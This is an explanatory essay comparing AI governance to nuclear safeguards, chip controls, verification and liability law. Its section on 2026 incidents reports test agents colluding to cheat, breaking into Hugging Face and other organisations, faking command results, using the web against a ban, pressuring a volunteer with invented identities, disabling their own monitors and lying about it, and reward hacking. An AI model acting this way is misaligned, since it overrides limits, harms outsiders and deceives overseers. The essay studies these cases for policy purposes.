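Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which an inspector can weigh. People who want to restrict advanced AI look for an input with the same properties and usually choose chips. Several proposals that Hatz reviews treat the supply chain for advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The comparison works fairly well for the chips but badly for the models people make with them.

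### How inspectors account for nuclear material

At regular stocktakings, IAEA inspectors compare a plant's ledger with the nuclear material that is actually there. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines the material unaccounted for as:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. Its ledger shows 450 kg. If the closing measurement is 448 kg, the operator has to explain the 2 kg difference.

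A gap between a plant's records and its measured stock can come from measurement problems as well as theft. Fuel rods are separate items, so a count of them should match the records exactly, but powders and liquids stick to pipes, and every measurement has some error. At plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency expects the error to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the plutonium handled. If such a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, the standard deviation would be about 8 kg, and a theft of 8 kg could easily go unnoticed. Inspectors therefore add seals, cameras and extra checks between stocktakings.

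Eight kilograms of plutonium is also the agency's "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of that isotope.

How often inspectors visit depends partly on how quickly a thief could use the material. By the glossary's estimate, a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that July. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% contained more than ten significant quantities.

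These figures are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. The IAEA reports that it already made more than 3,000 field verifications in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

Still, the system has important advantages. A bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago, and the agency has used the same figures for uranium since 1980. Taking plutonium from a store reduces the amount left there. A country can also run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so either activity is a warning.

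The main weakness of nuclear verification is material that a state never declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by the strongest systems for checking nonproliferation, arms limits or test bans. But earlier safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

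### Chips and data centres

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate computing hardware. Outsiders can detect large installations, owners can stop others from using their chips, engineers can measure computing power, and only a few companies make the chips. Training data, algorithms and finished models lack these properties.

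Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because each chip is a separate item, like a fuel rod, so a stocktaking should balance exactly. Their production is also concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government that controls those machines can limit how many chips a rival makes, much as nuclear suppliers restrict centrifuge parts. AI Frontiers argues that this concentration is temporary and that no input to AI can be withheld as effectively as plutonium.

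However, a large stock of chips reveals little about what its owner intends. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that no particular capability or mode separates peaceful AI from harmful AI the way enrichment levels separate reactor fuel from bomb material. Most AI chips are also used mainly to run existing models, so a country might buy a million of them because it has many chatbot users.

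Data centres are harder to hide than chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and its building may cover several football fields. Satellites can usually find such places, though an owner might hide one underground or inside a factory. But satellite images don't show whether the computers are training an AI model or rendering a film. A nuclear inspector can swab the walls of an enrichment plant and learn from the dust how highly the uranium was enriched. Computing leaves no comparable residue, so an inspector needs records from the operator or chips designed to keep them.

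### Weights, algorithms and people

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. They fit on a portable drive, and someone with an ordinary gigabit connection could copy them in a little over two hours. The owner would still have the original, so an inspector who applied the nuclear accounting formula to the weights would find nothing missing.

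Algorithms spread through papers, published code and people who change jobs. Nuclear knowledge has spread in the same way. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. But Pakistan then had to buy or make thousands of precise parts and spend years enriching uranium, which gave other governments more chances to notice. A stolen AI algorithm can reduce the amount of hardware the thief needs.

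| Input | Can outsiders see it? | Can they count it? | What can someone take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Only by inspection or through sales records | Yes, one by one | The chips, which the owner then lacks |
| Data centres | Usually, if they are large | Yes | Remote use, until the owner stops it |
| Training compute | Only with operators' records or monitored chips | Yes, in FLOP | Time on somebody else's chips |
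| Weights | No | Only the copies that people declare | A perfect copy |
| Algorithms | Only if someone publishes them | No | The idea |
| People | Partly, from hiring and publications | Yes, but a head count says little about skill | What they know, when they change jobs |

Controls on AI inputs are therefore most practical before training ends, while the developer still needs many chips in one place or closely connected. Once the weights exist, security at the company that holds them matters more than counting hardware.

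### How fast the required compute falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 4 × 10^24 in three years. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, it will need about 5 × 10^23.

The difference is easier to see as a number of chips. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and the table is based on an assumed 90 days of training at 40% of that speed. The power figures use the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for an eight-chip system, excluding cooling.

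| Compute needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, today | 32,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three years at 3-fold | 1,200 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years at 6-fold | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

The first training run needs an industrial site that a satellite could find, while the last would fit in a few rooms of an office building, even if chips did not improve. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably, although centrifuges made uranium easier to enrich. This is the largest difference between compute and uranium for long-term control.

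Published estimates of the rate vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025) combined scores from many tests and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly consistent with earlier work.

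Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, suggested a much higher figure the same month. In a quick analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he looked at how much less compute later developers need to match an existing ability. These developers may have better data than the first one, including text written by stronger models. If that rate lasted three years, a single H100 could match today's 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks. The rate seems very unlikely to last that long, but even a short period of such progress would make a fixed limit on compute obsolete.

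A regulator could lower the limit every year as training becomes more efficient, but would then have to monitor many more companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous. A high limit would still cover the newest models, because leading developers use efficiency gains to do larger training runs. Controls on training compute are therefore much better at influencing who gets a new ability first than at keeping others from getting it later.

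A limit on training would also miss some gains in ability. Daley notes that a model can gain abilities without a new training run when its user gives it more computing time to reason.

### Open-weight models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July AISI put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These figures are averages over tests, and an open model may trail by more on work nobody has measured. But if the figures are roughly right, they support Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that restricting closed models alone gains only months.

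Chip controls can delay the training of an open-weight model, but they do little to stop people from using it afterwards. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 32 costs $96 an hour.

Once a model is public, chips still limit how many copies of it someone can run. A criminal needs only one, while a state that wanted ten thousand copies searching for software flaws day and night would need a large data centre. Chip controls then restrain large organisations more than small groups, although fear of small groups is one of the main reasons for wanting nonproliferation.

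### The record of American chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The government extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant them.

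In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw calculating speed, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department set out conditions in January 2026, including a cap at half the volume sold to American customers. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. By contrast, governments that supply nuclear material would not normally allow sales of bomb-grade uranium in return for a share of the revenue. American officials evidently see chips partly as a commercial product, and any control on them depends on officials continuing to support it.

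Smuggling also weakened the controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s and were used together, they could carry out four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

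The range is so wide because nobody tracks chips after the first sale. An IAEA inspector who found a store of plutonium 8 kg short would demand an explanation, but a chip can pass through resellers in several countries before anyone asks where it is. By then, a shell company that handled it may have dissolved. Governments could partly fix this by registering and inspecting chips, so smuggling is better evidence against the present controls than against the idea of counting chips.

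Chinese developers have made strong models despite the restrictions. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, published with open weights in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. V3 shows what good engineers can do with modest hardware, but it is weak evidence about what tighter controls would achieve, because Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

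It is hard to say how much further Chinese laboratories would have got without the controls. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues feared that restrictions would push China to make its own chips, and by 2023 a Chinese factory was making fairly advanced ones for Huawei phones. Others replied that China had sought independence long before 2022. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, given Liang's complaint and the prices people paid smugglers, but clearly didn't keep them from building capable models.

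### Verifying an agreement on AI

A state can impose export controls on a rival unilaterally, but if rival states agreed to limit AI, each would also need to check that the other complied. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI tend to mix. The IAEA checks that civilian material inside a state stays civilian, while parties to an arms-control treaty check each other's weapons or tests. Chip inspections inside one country resemble the IAEA's work, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would resemble an arms-control treaty.

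Baker thinks verification of large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verification in the nuclear cases, provided that engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. One method comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. From time to time, each chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
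2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer for the matching records.
4. They repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records are genuine.

Suppose a country has a million chips of this kind and one developer uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who checked about 90 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For the same chance, they would have to check about 2,500 chips if the run needed only 1,200, and about 20,000 if it needed 150. More efficient algorithms therefore make cheating harder to catch, even when every chip is registered and reports its use accurately. Inspectors would miss unregistered chips altogether, much as they missed Iraq's secret sites.

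A simpler method checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, including the time for the question to reach it, must be within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for checking location. Location checks could expose some smuggling, but they don't show what a chip is calculating.

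In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and others describe six largely independent layers of checking, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

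All these methods measure hardware, and none shows how a model will behave. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. A file of model weights gives off no such signal. States could plausibly verify a promise to declare large training runs, but with present methods they are far from being able to verify a promise that military models will always obey orders.

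Daley tests these ideas on an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. One of the three warnings he draws from nuclear arms control is that data showing compliance also reveals secrets. Utilisation records that prove a run stayed below the limit could also reveal a laboratory's working methods, or how fast a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. Another is that better analysis makes this problem worse, because a rival can combine the records with satellite pictures and hiring data, or store them until it has better tools.

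His third warning concerns how much certainty is enough. During the test-ban debates, scientists found that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents of a treaty could present every remaining doubt as a reason to reject it. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point to ever more elaborate ways of splitting a training run between sites.

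According to Daley, the three problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubts, and opponents use the doubts to demand more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying. He wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected side check what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state. He also recommends that both sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Seismologists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban.

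Monitors have much less time with AI. The IAEA can sometimes find a diversion weeks later and be in time, since the thief still has to make bomb parts. A state that discovers a forbidden training run after it ends may have only hours before the model is first copied. Monitors would therefore have to catch the run before it ended, which would require frequent data from the chips and lead to more of the leaks that Daley worries about.

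Even good verification instruments might not lead to a treaty. Panda and McKeon conclude that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that agreements that count and cap weapons don't fit AI, because states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a cap on finished models, but a weaker one to an agreement to declare large training runs, which would only reduce surprises and leave the competition in place.

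### The value of a delay

Defenders of chip controls can accept most of this, because they only need to show that the controls delay rivals long enough to justify them. Suppose a country has a tenth of its rival's compute but learns about new algorithms at the same time. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the country can match the rival's present model after about 2.1 years. At 6-fold it needs 1.3 years, and at Scher's 60-fold, less than seven months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because this calculation leaves out any growth in the country's own stock of chips.

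Even a one-year delay might give a government time to replace vulnerable software in power stations, or let a leading developer spend some months on safety without losing its lead. Amodei argued after DeepSeek's success that efficiency gains make chips more valuable, because a company that can do more with each chip will want more of them. On this view, the side with more chips stays ahead as algorithms improve. This is plausible for the newest models. But a lead offers little protection from an ability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, because a rival or criminal who reaches that level late can still cause the harm.

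Horowitz and Kahn, in the AI Frontiers article, agree that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up, and ask how it will use that time. The drawbacks of controls depend partly on what the other side does in the meantime. Chinese officials have at times discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips in order to give domestic chipmakers more customers, and American restrictions have a similar effect. If Chinese factories learn to make comparable chips sooner as a result, the United States will have less control over the next generation of hardware than it had over this one.

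## Whether any of the comparisons covers systems that act on their own

Some AI systems now choose their own steps, and critics of all three comparisons think this makes every older technology a poor guide to AI. Uranium stays where its owner puts it, a motor runs when someone switches it on, and a spreadsheet calculates what its user typed. An AI agent is a program in which a model picks an action, such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result and picks the next one, often for hours with nobody watching. Landmines and the Slammer worm also did harm unattended, but their makers had fixed the response in advance, whereas an agent with a goal may find ways to reach it that its makers had not considered.

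Policies based on each comparison depend on people making the key decisions. Nuclear inspectors look for a state that diverts material, a sector regulator examines a use that a firm chose, and a court needs a defendant who made a decision.

### The case for a break with precedent

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested in a 2024 talk thinking of AI as something like a new digital species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already described a frightening version of this comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but humans became more capable, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. If people build something more capable than themselves, they may end up in the same position. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay to oppose the view of AI as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity",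 a phrase that *We’re already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025) quotes.

The species comparison is a reasonable warning but a poor basis for prediction. People design AI systems, test them and decide which ones to keep, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. Animals also fight for survival because evolution favoured those that did. A model has no such history, but its training does favour some behaviour over other behaviour, so the strength of the comparison depends on the evidence about what training rewards.

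The blogger oliviahelens argues, without relying on biology, that earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, while an AI system can act on the world itself after a short request. The system doesn't need wishes of its own, because somebody will give it a goal, and it can then hire people or other AI systems to pursue that goal.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want governments to treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of social actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that AI already exercises power over loans, job applications, financial trades and the flow of information, but they don't claim that it is conscious or deserves legal personhood. They would ask how to balance the four actors' powers, much as a constitution divides power between branches of government, rather than how to control a risky product.

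The paper's examples don't support the claim very well. A bank that lets a model decide on loans chose to do so and can stop, and the credit-scoring formulas of the 1990s already had this sort of power over borrowers. The automation comparison covers such cases. It fits less well for agents that depart from the task they were given, and the clearest examples of that came after the paper appeared in February 2026.

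Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has warned against building general-purpose agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. Bengio therefore agrees with his opponents that developers choose how autonomous a system is, but thinks they are choosing too much autonomy.

### Autonomy as a design choice

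In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five roles a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model can work with a user in any of these roles. An operator directs every step, while an observer can do little more than watch and press a stop button.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without first giving it good values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits on an AI system are outside it, in permissions, networks, laws and other people's defences, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Chemical plants are made safe in the same way, with valves, walls and alarms that don't make the chlorine any less poisonous. The guide came out ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, so the incidents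 of 2026 are a fair test of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, learned from the agents' records. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

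A day after the news broke, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, played down its significance in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He wrote that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told its models to attack, and that they did the task and "dutifully" reported the results. He argued that computers have only the goals people give them, and that anything else is a bug.

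Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company more directly. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering would have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomous machines conveniently absolves OpenAI and makes its products look powerful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports a good part of this. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in July did not know what this meant. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

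Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the test was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' ability. He and Khlaaf can both be right, because isolation that was adequate for last year's models may be negligent for this year's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail in ways their operators cannot foresee.

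The agents' records fit Kaplan's account less well than the first news did. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. Many kept attacking Hugging Face although they already had the right answer, because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got it. One paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to Greenblatt, more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately faked command results. The ones he describes were easily noticed trials, though, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

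The agents pursued OpenAI's goal of passing the test, or a distorted version of it, but nobody at OpenAI chose the means. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond, for whom a true rogue AI is one that has left its developer's computers and is evading human control. The agents fell far short of that, but they were more than a tool doing what its user asked. Even copies of one model did not all behave alike, as some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to join.

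### Other incidents

On 28 July, AISI found its own case in a hacking test for which it had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

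The 10 runs out of 122 were split unevenly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the assigned goal. This is what worries supporters of the species comparison, since almost any goal could have such by-products. A defender of ordinary engineering would point out that a general security alarm caught the agent and staff stopped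 every run within an hour.

Anthropic's disclosure in July best fits the bad-test reading. Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' data. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes these cases to misconfigured evaluations. A model told to break into computers will probably break into real ones if a mistake lets it reach them.

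Some failures did not involve hacking. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and one page had a form. This does not seem to show ambition on the model's part.

### What would tell the readings apart

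Better isolation stops break-ins whether or not the agent intends them, so fewer break-ins after a company improves its isolation would not show which reading is right. It would be more useful to measure how often agents try to break in, and whether they try less often when developers change the instructions, the surrounding software or the training.

OpenAI has published one such figure, from a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on the set-up, but the reduction may not be enough at scale. If agents misbehaved in one run out of 100 and the rate fell to one in 10,000, a company running a million tasks a day would still have about 100 attempts a day to catch.

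Training offers another possible fix. In an essay of September 2026 that Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* summarises, Bengio suggested that OpenAI had rewarded cheating without meaning to. The mechanism would be roughly this:

1. During training, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and a program or another model scores the result.
2. A cheat that the scorer doesn't notice earns as much as honest work.
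3. Training makes whatever earned the reward more likely next time.
4. When the model later meets a task it can't solve, it already has practice in looking for a way around the rules.

OpenAI's own analysis supports much of this. Complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and training then reinforced it. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898 in the test) that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the attack. If Bengio is right, the agents didn't need a will of their own to behave this way, and better scoring should make the behaviour rarer. But better scoring is difficult. In one of OpenAI's later disclosures, an agent got round a block to download 24 years of hospital data from a government site, and the model checking its work marked some of the answers correct without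 consistently flagging how the agent got them.

Evidence that agents persist against clear instructions would count more heavily for the species comparison. In October AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident from a written summary of the model's actions so far. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI edited the summary to make clear the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. The model sometimes agreed that continuing would be harmful but continued anyway. At other times it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13%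 for three other models.

These results are disturbing, but they don't quite test disobedience. AISI gave the model a fact about its target, not an order to stop, and the replays began after the model had gone wrong. The gap between 83% and 13% also shows that such persistence varies widely between models. Anthropic says its newer models are less prone to it, while AISI found similar behaviour in OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

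One case that OpenAI disclosed later comes closer to plain disobedience. An agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web found a way to use it through outside services. It kept developing the method after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over. This behavior is hard to explain as eagerness to complete the task, although we can't tell from one agent's record how common it is.

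Two cases from October don't fit either reading well. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one agent, which had been told not to send messages on the company's chat system, switched off the alerts meant for the security team. It seems to have followed its instructions too literally. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

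Both agents could alter the equipment meant to monitor them. The remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend still looks right, since accountants long ago solved a similar problem by not letting employees approve their own expenses. But their claim that control is not particularly hard looks weaker, because one of the best-funded AI companies had not applied the remedy three months after the Hugging Face attack, even though it had paused some training to improve security.

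### Older precedents that involve agents

Employees, companies, animals and pathogens can all do things that the person responsible for them did not intend, and the law has long dealt with each. None of its rules requires a theory of what the agent wanted before a victim can be compensated.

An employer is usually liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if it had forbidden the act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the path of a rival's, although the company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing its work, however badly. Under the same rule, an AI company could not escape liability by showing that it had instructed its model not to do what caused the harm. But employees are also deterred by the threat of losing their jobs or going to prison,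 and no comparable threat deters a model. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, would put that pressure on people instead. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he argues that companies will slow down only if they are clearly liable for the harm they cause.

Companies are the closest precedent for the fourth actor that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose. A company can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, and it must register and name directors whom a court can hold to account. Giving AI systems similar legal personality would be risky, because a system with little money could shield its maker from claims. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected, partly for this reason, and the Commission did not take up the idea.

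Animal law is a useful comparison because it sorts animals by how dangerous they are. In English law, the keeper of a dangerous kind of animal is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a barking dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured the people inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was tame but still held the circus liable, because elephants as a kind are dangerous. For a dog, it traditionally mattered whether the owner knew that this particular dog was vicious. AI models could fall under either rule. If dangerous persistence is common to all very capable models, the elephant rule fits. If it differs as much between models as Anthropic's replays suggest, the dog rule fits better, and a developer that had published an 83% attack rate would find it hard to deny knowing about the danger.

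Neither rule works well if nobody can find the keeper. An escaped agent might keep itself running on various computers across the internet, which would make it hard to say who should pay for the damage, according to a University of Copenhagen notice (2026) about *AI Safety Newsletter #78* from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

Governments try to prevent dangerous pathogens from escaping. American laboratories must register before holding certain viruses and bacteria and must report any release, and the government vets their staff. In 1978, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. Over the next few years, governments reduced the known stocks of the virus to two sites, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Fowler compares the AI incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory.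 The comparison suits hacking tests well, because in both cases researchers want to study something dangerous that everyone else wants contained.

Unlike a virus, an AI agent can study its container. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before July, but the agents still got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Anyone running such tests therefore has to assume that the environment has unknown flaws, and keep the most capable agents on machines with no route to the internet. Cutting off the internet makes the test less like a real attack, which is why AISI gave its agents access.

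## Which comparison existing laws follow

Most laws that cover AI regulate how people use it, an approach that the new-technology and automation comparisons support. Since 2024 lawmakers have also written rules for the developers of the largest models, and some of these rules resemble parts of nuclear regulation, such as the requirement to report accidents to an authority. But no European or American rule includes the central requirement of reactor licensing, that an authority approve the work before it begins.

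The table sorts the main rules by what triggers them. The last column names the comparison whose logic each rule fits, though lawmakers may not have reasoned from that comparison.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Sanction | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit, with or without AI | Give specific reasons and don't discriminate | Damages | Automation |
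| US computer crime law | Someone breaks into a computer, with or without AI | Stay out | Fines and prison | Automation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, such as hiring, or a safety role in a regulated product | Manage risks, allow human oversight and assess the system before sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | New technology |
| EU AI Act, general models with "systemic risk" | Training above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Notify the Commission, test, reduce risks, report incidents | The same fines, and possible withdrawal | Nuclear, in part |
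| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Nuclear, in part |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nuclear, in part |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering the public a service that can influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the authorities | Suspension of the service | Nuclear in form only |
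| US Executive Order 14409 | The government finds advanced hacking ability | None for developers, who may offer early access | None | Nuclear, but voluntary |
| White House Accord | A company signs | Controls, audits and board oversight | None | None clearly |

A law's resemblance to nuclear regulation is poor evidence of the motive behind it, as California's SB 53 shows. The law makes AI developers report serious incidents, as reactor operators must. But the expert report that shaped it, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), relied heavily on the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which knew about the harm their products did and kept quiet. The report mentioned nuclear weapons to argue that people can foresee some harms, and did not propose a reactor-style licence.

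### The European Union's product-safety law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, states its model openly. Its preamble says the rules should be consistent with the framework that the EU already uses for products such as lifts and toys. Under that framework, a manufacturer sells a product in roughly these steps:

1. It checks the product against legal requirements, usually by following detailed technical standards.
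2. It documents the result. For some riskier products, an approved outside body must examine it too.
3. It attaches the CE mark and starts selling.
4. Public authorities can test the product later and order a recall.

The AI Act applies this procedure to "high-risk" systems. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system. The outside body often has to assess medical device software, so a tool like Epic's sepsis predictor could face an independent check before hospitals bought it.

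An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those checks to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards weren't ready. This somewhat supports Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' objection that certification works badly when nobody can specify the risks in advance, although standards bodies are also slow with ordinary products.

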